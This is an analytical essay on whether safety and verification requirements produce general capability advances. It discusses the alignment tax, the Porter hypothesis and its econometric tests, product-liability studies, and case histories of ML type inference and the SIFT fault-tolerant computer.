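# Safety and verification demands as a source of capability breakthroughs

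## The claim and how to test it

A safety or verification demand is a requirement that a system avoid harm, or that its makers show it to be correct, set before the work to meet it begins. An aviation authority makes such a demand when it requires evidence about flight software before an aircraft carries passengers, as does a research group when it sets out to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. Meeting these demands takes time and money, but people who work on AI safety and software verification often say that strict demands have repeatedly produced general advances, meaning improvements in what systems can do that people not subject to the original demand go on to use. The usual examples are type systems, verified compilers and verified kernels in software, and learning from human feedback and interpretability in AI.

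The claim has three parts that need different evidence. The existence claim is that some demands led to general advances. The frequency claim is that demands lead to such advances often enough for someone who sets a new demand to expect one from it. The causal claim is that without the demand, the advance would have come much later or not at all.

A list of examples can establish only the existence claim. Suppose a list contains ten demands that led to well-known advances. That is a high success rate if engineers worked under twelve demands in those years, but a low one if they worked under two thousand. The list would look the same in both cases because people remember and report successes more than failures. A list also cannot establish that the demands caused the advances, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the demands.

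AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), published such a list in its 2025 essay *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*. The essay offers ten papers as evidence against the assumption that safety always reduces performance. A few good examples are enough to refute that assumption, though not all ten are good. One of them, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin and colleagues, is about performance that models lose. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The essay also suggests that aligned approaches may perform best in general, but ten chosen papers cannot support that.

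Less formal writing takes the same step from cases to a rule. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two safety methods that seemed to make systems more capable, says the literature has many more, and then asks how far alignment and capability differ. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which researchers treat claims that a system is safe as conjectures that must survive severe tests, not as summaries of observed successes. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Claims about the benefits of safety work can reasonably be held to the same standard.

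### Programs and proofs

Compilers and operating-system kernels attract strict demands because so much other software depends on them. A compiler translates the code people write into the instructions a processor runs. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into incorrect instructions, and the programmer won't find the error by rereading the original code. A kernel controls the hardware directly and divides memory, processor time and devices among all the other programs. A fault in the kernel can expose or corrupt everything that runs on top of it.

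A type system is a set of rules that a compiler uses to catch misuse of data before a program runs. Every value has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that would multiply a name by a date. More elaborate type systems rule out subtler mistakes, and some help guarantee memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not.

Passing the type rules does not usually show that a program does its particular job. To show that, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. The specification of a sorting routine might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items that were in the input. A tester would run the routine on thousands of lists and look for a failure. Formal verification instead provides a computer-checked mathematical proof that the routine meets its specification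 on every possible list. Engineers and mathematicians develop many such proofs in proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle. People or AI write proofs in this software, and a small trusted core checks every step. The author need not be trustworthy, because the core rejects a bad step no matter who wrote it.

The specification itself has no such protection. If it omits the requirement that the output contain the input's items, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass.

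### Language models

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers first pretrain it by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

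Post-training turns a language model into something people can use. Developers typically start with examples of good answers. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score outputs, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the model's reasoning.

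None of these procedures shows developers how the network arrives at an output. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it gives its outputs. The overview *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* describes researchers who work from the bottom up, reverse-engineering small components such as single neurons. Others start with a concept people already have and look for traces of it in the network.

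### The alignment tax

In AI, the cost of safety is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, defines it in its entry *Alignment Tax* as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The tax could range from zero, which would give developers no reason to leave alignment out, to a level at which aligning the system makes it useless.

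An alignment tax can take different forms. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates lost performance, the expense of development and the delay before release. It suggests measuring lost performance by how much more computing an aligned model needs when in use to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

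Most researchers use test scores instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the tax as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training, and $\Phi$ is the score on $D_{\text{eval}}$, a set of general tests. If a model scores 70 before safety training and 67 after, the tax is 3 points. If it scores 72 after, the tax is −2, which is called a negative alignment tax. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported a negative tax for process supervision in mathematics, and the essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* presents a negative tax, rather than zero tax, as the best case.

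The survey of trustworthiness in reasoning models defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which rules out a negative tax. A different survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. This is the better approach because the tax can be positive or negative depending on the model and the test, so a single figure applies only to the model and test used. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues gave models a prompt designed to make them helpful, honest and harmless, then gave them two Python programming tests. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse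 with the prompt.

A model can have a negative performance tax and still have a positive development tax. Customers may prefer InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to GPT-3, the model it started from. But Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3.

Even a well-measured negative tax doesn't establish the causal claim, because it only compares a model with and without a technique. Establishing the claim also takes historical evidence about why people invented the technique and whether someone with no interest in safety would have invented it a few months later. A positive tax doesn't refute the claim either, because a demand can make its own system slower or more expensive and still produce a tool that others find valuable.

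### Four questions for each case

One test is whether a contract, standard, grant proposal or dated paper shows that somebody asked for safety or correctness before the result. Without such a record, a developer can later relabel a performance gain as safety work, which critics call safetywashing. Public subsidies for alignment would add to the temptation. One reader of the AE Studio essay objected that companies could collect them by misrepresenting capability work as safety work.

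*Did people without the demand use the result?* If a games studio adopts a verification tool because it saves time, that is evidence of a general advance, whereas adoption by a medical device maker because a regulator insists shows only that the tool met a demand. AE Studio applies this reasoning to RLHF, saying that the leading companies use it because competition requires it, and not necessarily because they care about alignment.

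*Did the demand cause the improvement, rather than a rewrite, extra effort or new hardware?* This is harder to settle. Suppose engineers replace a twenty-year-old library with a verified one that runs twice as fast. The proof may have let them remove checks that the old code needed. But they also started afresh, knew the old code's mistakes, and wrote for modern processors, so an unverified rewrite might have been just as fast. A useful test would compare the verified library with an unverified rewrite by an equally good team. In machine learning, the equivalent is a control model that receives the same amount of training on data unrelated to safety.

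*Would the advance have come at about the same time anyway?* Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the demand, but there are clues. If a group with purely commercial aims reached the same idea independently within a year, the demand made little difference to the date. If the idea lay unused for decades until someone needed it for safety, the demand probably mattered a good deal. Another reader of the AE Studio essay pointed out that the same techniques could be invented for either purpose and then serve the other, in which case the order of events may be an accident.

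A demand with a known date and a body of outside users are enough to show that a case exists. The causal claim also needs a fair comparison and a plausible counterfactual, and few kinds of evidence supply both. A controlled experiment can isolate what a technique does to a model but cannot show who would otherwise have discovered it. A case history tends to be better evidence about who else might have made the discovery, but weaker evidence of the technique's effect. Measuring how often demands lead to breakthroughs requires a count that includes the demands nobody tells stories about, so well-examined successes are not enough, however many there are.

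### What depends on the answer

Some people think safety work slows developers down, others think its benefits make up for the resources it uses, and others think it speeds up the technology it is meant to restrain.

Many people in industry and government believe that safety slows developers down. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that industry insiders doubt anyone can reconcile the race for AI supremacy with the push for safety. AE Studio, which has met lawmakers in Washington, describes policymakers and investors who associate "safety" with compliance costs and lost market share. Some of the people most worried about AI also think safety is demanding, but they see this as a reason not to rush. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and a co-author write that aligning superintelligence "doesn't come free", and that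 rushing ahead would forfeit its benefits.

AE Studio itself argues that safety work adds at least as much capability as it takes away. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a related reason: people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, so unsolved alignment problems may hold capability back. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers would move to a less aligned rival. Companies would adopt a technique with a negative tax, meaning one that improves performance, without any law or goodwill.

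People who say that safety work speeds up the technology may accept the same facts but regret them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well meant, hastens progress toward catastrophic capabilities. The dispute continued in November 2026, when Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, summarised one side's argument that companies must align a model before they can deploy it, so work on aligning present-day models helps the leading laboratories go faster without making superintelligence safer. Halberstadt disagrees. In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), he predicts that laboratories without good methods would not slow down but would find easy tricks that appear to work. Both sides are making claims about what developers would do if nobody did the safety work.

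Proposals to slow AI development depend on the answer too. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to move computing power from capability research to serving customers and safety research. In their worked example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. If safety research regularly yields general advances, some of the computing moved out of capability research will still advance capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and would rather count harmless work as capability research than classify capability research as something else. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*,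 models a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research will work. In his simulations, the regulator loses little by committing early unless safety work also advances capability. If it does, the losses from each rule change, and so does the set of rules the regulator can adopt.

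## Theory and industry data on whether strict rules spur innovation

### The best design under a restriction

Economists have a simple reason to doubt that a safety demand could ever improve performance. A demand rules out some designs and adds none. Every design it leaves was already available, so engineers who wanted the best performance could have chosen it anyway. If $X$ is the set of all possible designs, $S$ is the set of safe ones among them, and $f(x)$ is the performance of design $x$, then

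$$\max_{x \in S} f(x) \le \max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

The two sides are equal if the best design happens to be safe. The left side can never be larger.

This inequality compares the best safe design with the best design of any kind, and engineers seldom have either. Suppose current practice scores 70 on some measure of performance, the best safe design would score 85, and the best design of any kind would score 100. A rule that allows only safe designs, and leads engineers to the best of them, raises performance by 15 points but leaves it 15 points below the best possible. The alignment tax is therefore −15 relative to current practice and +15 relative to the best possible design, and both figures are correct.

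Whether the rule caused an improvement depends on the score the engineers would have reached by putting the same effort into an unrestricted search. If they would have reached 80, the rule added 5 points, and if they would have reached 90, it took away 5. Nobody observes the score from an unrestricted search. People who expect firms to find most worthwhile improvements without help will put it well above 70, while people who think firms overlook many of them will put it close to 70.

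The inequality also assumes a single decision-maker. If rivals can copy part of what each firm learns from research, every firm may sensibly spend less on research than would be best for all of them. A rule that makes them all spend more can then leave them all better off. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of this kind, in which a rule moves an industry from low to high investment in research.

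### How a demand could still help

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought that the main difficulty in improving a technology is often deciding where to look. In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), he pointed out that a business always has a reason to cut costs, but this reason applies equally to every cost, so it gives engineers no direction. He used the term "focusing devices" for events and constraints that do give engineers a direction, such as a factory bottleneck, a strike, or a law.

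One of his examples is a railway bridge. In the 1840s the Admiralty restricted the size and form of any bridge across the Menai Straits in Wales so that ships could pass through. No existing method of building met the restrictions, so the engineers invented one, and in the process learned a great deal about the strength of iron beams, plates and girders. Other engineers soon used this knowledge in cranes, ships, steam engines and multistorey buildings. The advance was general because it was useful to engineers who didn't have to meet the Admiralty's restrictions.

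Rosenberg's other cases suggest that safety is no better than other pressures at focusing a search. When boiler-makers in Manchester went on strike, their employer William Fairbairn devised a riveting machine with which two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. A wartime blockade that cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates led German chemists to perfect nitrogen fixation. If any urgent and specific problem can focus a search, a breakthrough should be credited to a safety demand only when nothing else would have made the problem urgent.

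Rosenberg wrote that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and that "new constraints are good for you" is nonsense as a general proposition, though constraints have sometimes proved beneficial. He did not think anyone understood creativity or social systems well enough to say when constraints help. He also saw no systematic relation between the size of a stimulus and the size of the discovery that follows it, which makes it hard to plan for breakthroughs by setting demands.

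Verification can help even when no one has overlooked anything. Suppose a programmer can make an encryption routine 30 percent faster by rearranging its instructions by hand, but the result is too intricate for any reviewer to be confident in it. A careful company would keep the slow version. If the programmer can prove that both versions always produce the same output, the company can switch, as Amazon has done with some of its optimised code. Demands for proof also give people a reason to build reliable checkers, and programs can use them to search for solutions by generating thousands of candidates and keeping those that pass. AI developers use proof checkers this way in training.

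The inequality holds for any fixed set of designs, but a proof tool enlarges the set that engineers are able or willing to use. Once the tool exists, engineers who face no safety or verification demands can use it too.

Close inspection can also expose waste. A factory that must account for its solvent emissions has to measure where the solvent goes, and its managers may find that they are throwing away material they paid for. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) cite a study of ten makers of printed circuit boards in which pollution-control staff started 13 of 33 major process changes, and 12 of those 13 reduced costs.

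Finally, a requirement can force a simpler design. After Japan passed a recycling law in 1991, Hitachi redesigned its appliances to be quicker to take apart. The number of parts fell by 16 percent in a washing machine and 30 percent in a vacuum cleaner, which also made the machines easier to assemble. Similarly, to prove a property of a large program, engineers usually have to divide it into parts and state exactly what each part requires of the others. Clear divisions make the program easier to change later, even if nobody finishes the proof.

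### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have spent three decades testing a closely related claim about pollution. In 1991, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that strict environmental rules often make the firms that obey them more competitive. Porter and van der Linde argued in a 1995 paper that properly designed standards can trigger innovation whose benefits, which they called "innovation offsets", cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it.

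Their argument rests on two observations. Pollution is usually a sign of waste, since a factory paid for whatever goes up its chimney, and managers have limited attention and miss profitable opportunities. In a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme, nearly 80 percent of reported lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining.

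Porter and van der Linde also collected cases from industry. Raytheon, an electronics and defence company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this would be impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to use and improved average product quality. The paper's broadest evidence comes from INFORM, an environmental research organisation that studied 181 waste-prevention activities at 29 chemical plants and found only one that had raised costs overall.

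The INFORM result is less impressive than it looks. It covers projects that plants undertook, and managers had presumably turned down many that looked expensive. The plants also cited waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation. Porter and van der Linde conceded in a footnote that a list of cases, however long, cannot replace testing across many industries, though they thought the available data left little choice but to rely on cases. A paper from the Environmental Law Institute also warns of possible selection bias in industry examples of this kind.

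Much of the later argument was about what the hypothesis meant. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), separated three versions:

- In the weak version, regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, because firms look for cheaper ways to comply. Jaffe and Palmer noted that this innovation must cost firms more than it earns them, for the reason given by the inequality above.
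- In the narrow version, only certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that set a result and leave firms to choose the method.
- In the strong version, firms ordinarily miss profitable opportunities, and the shock of a new rule leads them to products or processes that both comply and increase profits.

None of these is quite the claim about general advances. Even the strong version is only about the regulated firm's profits, which a rule could raise through small repairs to each firm's own plant that help no one else.

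The best-known reply is *Tightening Environmental Standards*, by the economists Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995). They accepted that offsets exist but considered them special cases, minuscule compared with the cost of controlling pollution. They wrote that "there is no free lunch here" and that environmental programmes must justify their costs by the benefits of a cleaner environment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives the figures behind this judgment. The United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and estimated offsets were less than $2 billion, or under 2% of that spending.

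Porter and van der Linde thought such figures were biased, because a firm can easily count what it spends on a filter but not what it saves by redesigning a process. They also showed that early estimates tend to be too high. Paper producers had predicted compliance costs of $16.40 per ton, but the actual costs were between $4.00 and $5.50. This is good evidence that people underestimate innovation when they predict the cost of a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule paid for itself, since producers still had to spend at least $4.00 per ton. Ambec and colleagues report the same outcome for the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, where costs fell far below projections but compliance still cost more than it saved.

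### Tests on industry data

Jaffe and Palmer tested whether firms do more research after the cost of pollution rules goes up. They used American data on 24 groups of manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991 and estimated this equation:

$$\log(\mathrm{R\&D}_{it}) = \beta_1 \log(V_{it}) + \beta_2 \log(G_{it}) + \beta_3 \log(P_{i,t-1}) + \alpha_i + \mu_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\mathrm{R\&D}_{it}$ is what industry $i$ spent on its own research in year $t$, $V$ is the industry's size, measured by value added, $G$ is government-funded research, and $P$ is pollution-control spending in the previous year. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for permanent differences between industries, $\mu_t$ for changes that affect all industries in the same year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The main coefficient, $\beta_3$, is the percentage change in research spending associated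 with a 1 percent change in pollution-control spending.

Jaffe and Palmer estimated $\beta_3$ at about 0.15, so an industry whose pollution-control spending rose by 10 percent tended to spend about 1.5 percent more on research the next year. When they left out $\alpha_i$, the estimate fell to about −0.12, because high-technology industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly regulated industries would therefore have suggested that regulation suppresses research. Comparing safety-conscious software companies with the rest can mislead in the same way.

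Jaffe and Palmer also estimated a similar equation for successful patent applications, but found no detectable effect of pollution-control spending. They could not say whether the regulated firms had begun to think more creatively or had only paid for an expensive diversion from other research. They acknowledged that their measure of strictness was imperfect, because an industry that finds a cheap way to comply reports low costs however strict the rule is. The 0.15 estimate is also an average over industries that differed widely, with estimates above 0.8 for electronic components and about −0.3 for fabricated metal products.

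Other researchers counted only environmental patents, and every such study that Ambec and colleagues list found a positive relationship with regulation. Together with Jaffe and Palmer's result for all patents, this suggests that rules influence what firms invent more than how much they invent. If safety demands work the same way, they would reliably produce safety inventions but would produce general advances only when those inventions had other uses.

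Support for the strong version is weaker. Most of the studies in the 2013 review found that regulation reduced the productivity of regulated firms. The most complete test used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries to trace the effects of regulation through innovation to profit. Firms that reported stricter rules innovated more, and this innovation improved their business performance. But the rules also harmed performance directly, and the gains from innovation offset only part of this harm.

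Timing may explain some of the negative results. Many studies compared regulation and productivity in the same year, before firms had time to innovate in response. A study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year but raised it slightly in the second and further in the third and fourth, more than making up the initial loss. It was the only study in the review to follow firms over such a period, and one province is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

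Ambec and colleagues also report economist David Popp's explanation of how the case studies and the industry data can both be right. Most research projects earn little and a few earn a great deal, so some firms will recover the whole cost of a rule and become the case studies, even though the average firm loses money. Safety demands in computing could easily have followed the same pattern.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), a later and much larger review, pooled over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions and countries than in studies of plants, firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb regard this as consistent with the strong version. The same pattern would appear if the benefits of regulation went largely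 to firms other than those that paid for it, which would matter a good deal for the claim about general advances. But the pattern could have other causes, because countries differ in many ways besides their environmental rules.

*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a more recent meta-analysis by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that regulation generally increased green innovation. This supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but only for the kind of innovation the rules target.

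The narrow version, that flexible rules spur more innovation than inflexible ones, matters most to people who write rules, and the evidence on it conflicts. Ambec and colleagues found considerable support for flexible instruments such as taxes and tradable permits. But *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) describes newer studies in which inflexible policies were associated with more green patents, while market-based policies had no significant effect or were associated with fewer. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes raised both productivity and research investment in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. The study used data on 48 countries from 1995 to 2021, so this difference probably isn't due to a few unusual cases. It suggests that a rule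 works only where firms have the money and skills to respond to it.

### Safety liability

Pollution mostly harms people other than the customer. Product liability, the duty to pay for injuries that a product causes, is closer to what people usually mean by safety. It makes injuries expensive for the manufacturer but, unlike a rule, does not state in advance what the manufacturer must do to prevent them.

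Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing firms with different expected liability costs. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over faulty designs. However, a firm's liability costs depend partly on what it makes, so some of the relationship may reflect differences between products.

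Galasso and Luo have studied two events that changed the risks for one group of medical devices and left others largely alone. Comparing the two groups before and after each event removes many of the differences that would distort a simple comparison of firms. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they examined implants. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them. Polymer suppliers became unwilling to sell to implant makers. Patenting of implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices, while patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

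Their *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) found the opposite response. In late 2009, news reports revealed that some CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. Manufacturers of radiation diagnostic devices responded with more patents, particularly for technology that reduces the risk, and with more new products cleared for sale in the United States. The news changed how buyers saw the danger more than it changed the law, so this isn't strictly a test of liability.

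The companies at risk in the two events had different options. A scanner manufacturer could design a machine that used less radiation and sell it to worried hospitals. A polymer supplier had no control over the design of a jaw implant and earned little from the material in it, so its cheapest protection was to leave the market. Pressure for safety seems more likely to lead to invention when it falls on a company that can fix the problem and charge for the solution.

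### From factories to software and AI

Some of these findings should carry over to computing better than others. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a report from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, identifies twelve conditions that influence whether regulation leads to innovation, and advises policymakers to study the ones they can't control before setting a goal. Software and AI differ from factories on several of these conditions.

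The argument from waste applies well to programming errors. A memory error, like spilled solvent, costs a company money, in this case through crashes and the time engineers spend finding the cause, so a demand that prevents such errors may pay for itself. The argument is harder to apply to a demand that a chatbot refuse to help make weapons, because the developer lost nothing by allowing those answers apart from harm to its reputation and possible lawsuits. If training for refusals improves a model in other ways, another mechanism has to explain it.

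The strong version also depends on how hard people have already searched, because it requires neglected opportunities. These are more likely in a twenty-year-old library that nobody wants to touch than in the test scores by which AI companies compete. In terms of the earlier example, the library may be at 70 when ordinary effort would bring it to 80, and a demand for correctness could be the only reason anyone makes that effort. Companies already spend enormous sums on raising their models' scores, so a safety demand has less neglect to correct there and would have to contribute something new, such as a better training signal.

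A chemical plant's improved process may fit only that plant, but a compiler or training method can be copied around the world at almost no cost. Most of the industry studies measured the productivity or profits of regulated firms, so they would have missed benefits that spread to others. Their negative results are therefore weak evidence that strict demands fail to produce general advances in computing, but stronger evidence that the organisation meeting a demand should expect to bear the cost.

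Slow returns and scarce researchers make strict rules less likely to spur innovation in AI. The gains in Quebec took two to four years to appear, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period. Jaffe and Palmer also noted that the supply of research resources is nearly fixed in the short run, so more research in regulated industries may mean less elsewhere. AI companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers and limited computing power. An estimate of what a safety demand contributed should subtract what those researchers and computers would otherwise have produced.

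The implant case suggests that it matters who is liable. Much software depends on free components whose maintainers earn nothing from them, and a maintainer who became liable for every product that used a component might withdraw it. A company that sells a finished AI system is more like the scanner manufacturer, because it can change the system and charge customers for the improvement.

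## Two case histories from the 1970s: type inference and Byzantine agreement

Case histories can show how a particular demand leads someone to a particular idea, which averages over many firms cannot. Two projects from the 1970s left enough papers, contract reports and memoirs to follow this step by step. In Edinburgh, the computer scientist Robin Milner wanted proof software in which no program could produce a false theorem, and the language he designed for it influenced the type systems of many later languages. In California, the research institute SRI International set out to design a computer reliable enough to fly an airliner, and its researchers worked out how many computers it takes to reach agreement when some are faulty.

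### A language that could not fake a theorem

Milner began a proof assistant named LCF at Stanford University and built a new version at Edinburgh between 1973 and 1978. Proofs can take many small steps, so LCF's users wrote programs called tactics to find some of them. *The History of Standard ML* (MacQueen, Harper and Reppy, 2020) explains that the language for controlling LCF at Stanford was Lisp, which checks types only while a program runs and could not protect a data type from outside interference. Milner planned to replace Lisp with a language in which a bug in a user's code could not lead to an invalid proof.

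Milner did this by making "theorem" an abstract type in his language, ML (for "metalanguage"). A program can create values of an abstract type only through a fixed set of operations, and for theorems these were the axioms and inference rules of the logic. One typical rule takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". If a tactic passes this rule a number instead of a theorem, the compiler rejects the program, and if it passes two theorems that don't fit together, the rule fails. A tactic can therefore be long and full of mistakes without ever producing a false theorem, as long as the rules and the type checker are correct.

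Milner based the framework of ML on ISWIM, a language that Peter Landin had described in the mid-1960s. ISWIM had no compile-time types, so Milner had to add them. The simplest method was to give every function one fixed type, which would have been enough to protect the theorems. But programmers would then have needed separate functions to reverse a list of numbers and a list of theorems. Milner was used to the flexibility of Lisp and didn't want to lose it.

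### How the compiler works out a type

A function is polymorphic if it works on values of many types. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, uses the example of map, which applies a function to every item in a list. Given a function that counts letters and the list "cat", "horse", map returns the list 3, 5. Its definition is:

$$\text{map}(f, m) = \text{if null}(m) \text{ then nil else cons}(f(\text{hd}(m)),\ \text{map}(f, \text{tl}(m)))$$

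Here null tests whether a list is empty, nil is the empty list, hd gives the first item, tl gives the rest, and cons puts an item at the front of a list. The programmer has not stated any types, but the compiler can infer them:

1. The function null accepts only lists, so $m$ must be a list of items of some unknown type $\alpha$.
2. The first item, hd($m$), therefore has type $\alpha$. The definition applies $f$ to it, so $f$ takes an $\alpha$ and returns a value of some type $\beta$.
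3. The function cons needs an item and a list of items of the same type. Its item here has type $\beta$, so the list that map returns must be a list of $\beta$.
4. The two branches of the "if" must have the same type, so nil is here an empty list of $\beta$.

The type of map is therefore

$$(\alpha \to \beta) \times \alpha\ \text{list} \to \beta\ \text{list}$$

The definition of map doesn't determine $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so the compiler leaves them as variables, and each use of map can give them different types. One of Milner's examples uses map twice in one expression, first to turn a list of words into their lengths and then to turn the lengths into their square roots.

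Each of the four steps requires two type expressions to be equal. The compiler solves these equations by unification, an algorithm J. A. Robinson published in 1965. Unification looks for values of the unknowns that make two expressions equal, without restricting them more than necessary. If a programmer passes map the number 7 instead of a list, the compiler would have to make "$\alpha$ list" equal to "integer". No choice of $\alpha$ does that, so it reports an error.

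Milner proved that a program that passes this check cannot "go wrong", for example by adding an integer to a truth value. The compiled program therefore does not need to check types as it runs, which makes it more efficient. Damas and Milner then proved, in *Principal type-schemes for functional programs* (1982), that for the part of ML without assignment, the algorithm always finds the most general type an expression can have.

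### A failure rate too low to test

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by giving up some of their natural stability. A computer would have to keep such an aircraft steady, and the crew could not take over if it failed. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) gives the target for the whole flight-control system as a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, in a ten-hour flight. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked only that catastrophic failures be extremely unlikely. SRI arrived at the number by reading about the risks that society accepts and talking to NASA staff, according to *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984).

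No single computer came close. A good integrated circuit failed about $10^{-7}$ times per hour, and a computer needed several hundred of them. With 300 circuits, the chance of a failure in ten hours is roughly

$$300 \times 10^{-7} \times 10 = 3 \times 10^{-4}$$

which is 300,000 times the target. SRI's machine, SIFT, therefore ran each critical task on several ordinary computers and took a majority vote on the results.

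The target also ruled out testing as a way to show that SIFT was reliable enough, because a billion ten-hour flights would take one machine more than a million years. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) concluded in *SIFT* that they would have to prove the system's reliability mathematically, and wrote that this need was a major influence on the design. For the proof, they could not ignore any failure whose probability they couldn't quantify, so they had to plan for the worst possible behaviour of a broken part, "even though that behavior may seem unrealistically malicious."

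### Why three computers are not enough

The first difficulty was keeping the SIFT computers' separate clocks within about 50 millionths of a second of each other. The traditional method used three clocks. Each computer read all three and set its own to the middle value, on the assumption that one faulty clock could not pull that value far from the correct time.

Suppose clock A reads 100 and clock B reads 102. Clock C is faulty, and its signal is so degraded that A's computer reads it as 98 while B's computer reads it as 104. A's computer sees 98, 100 and 102, so it keeps the middle value, 100. B's computer sees 100, 102 and 104, so it keeps 102. Neither computer ever corrects its clock, and the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. Engineers now use the term Byzantine fault for a fault like C's, which gives different information to different parts of a system.

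No rule can guarantee agreement among three computers if one of them may be faulty. Suppose computer S reads a sensor and passes the value to P and Q. If P and Q both work, they must settle on the same value, and if S works, every working computer must use the value S sent. Suppose P receives 1 from S, but Q reports that it received 0. P would receive the same messages whether S sent conflicting values or Q misreported. If Q is faulty, then S works and P must use 1, so P must use 1 whenever it receives these messages. Q received 0, so for the same reason it must use 0. But if S is faulty, P and Q both work and have settled on different values. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a faulty computer's later messages can be consistent with its earlier ones.

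A fourth computer, R, solves the problem. After S has sent its value, P, Q and R each tell the other two what they received, and each takes the majority of its three values. If S is faulty and sends 1 to P and Q but 0 to R, the result is as follows:

| Computer | Received from S | Reported by the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 (Q), 0 (R) | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 (P), 0 (R) | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 (P), 1 (Q) | 1 |

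All three now hold the same set of values, so they reach the same result whatever S sent. If there is no majority, all three record S as faulty. If S works and R is faulty, P and Q each have the true value twice, once from S and once from the other, and R's false report cannot outvote it. In SIFT every computer took a turn as the source, so all the working computers ended up with the same list of clock readings. They then discarded readings too far from the rest and set their clocks to the median.

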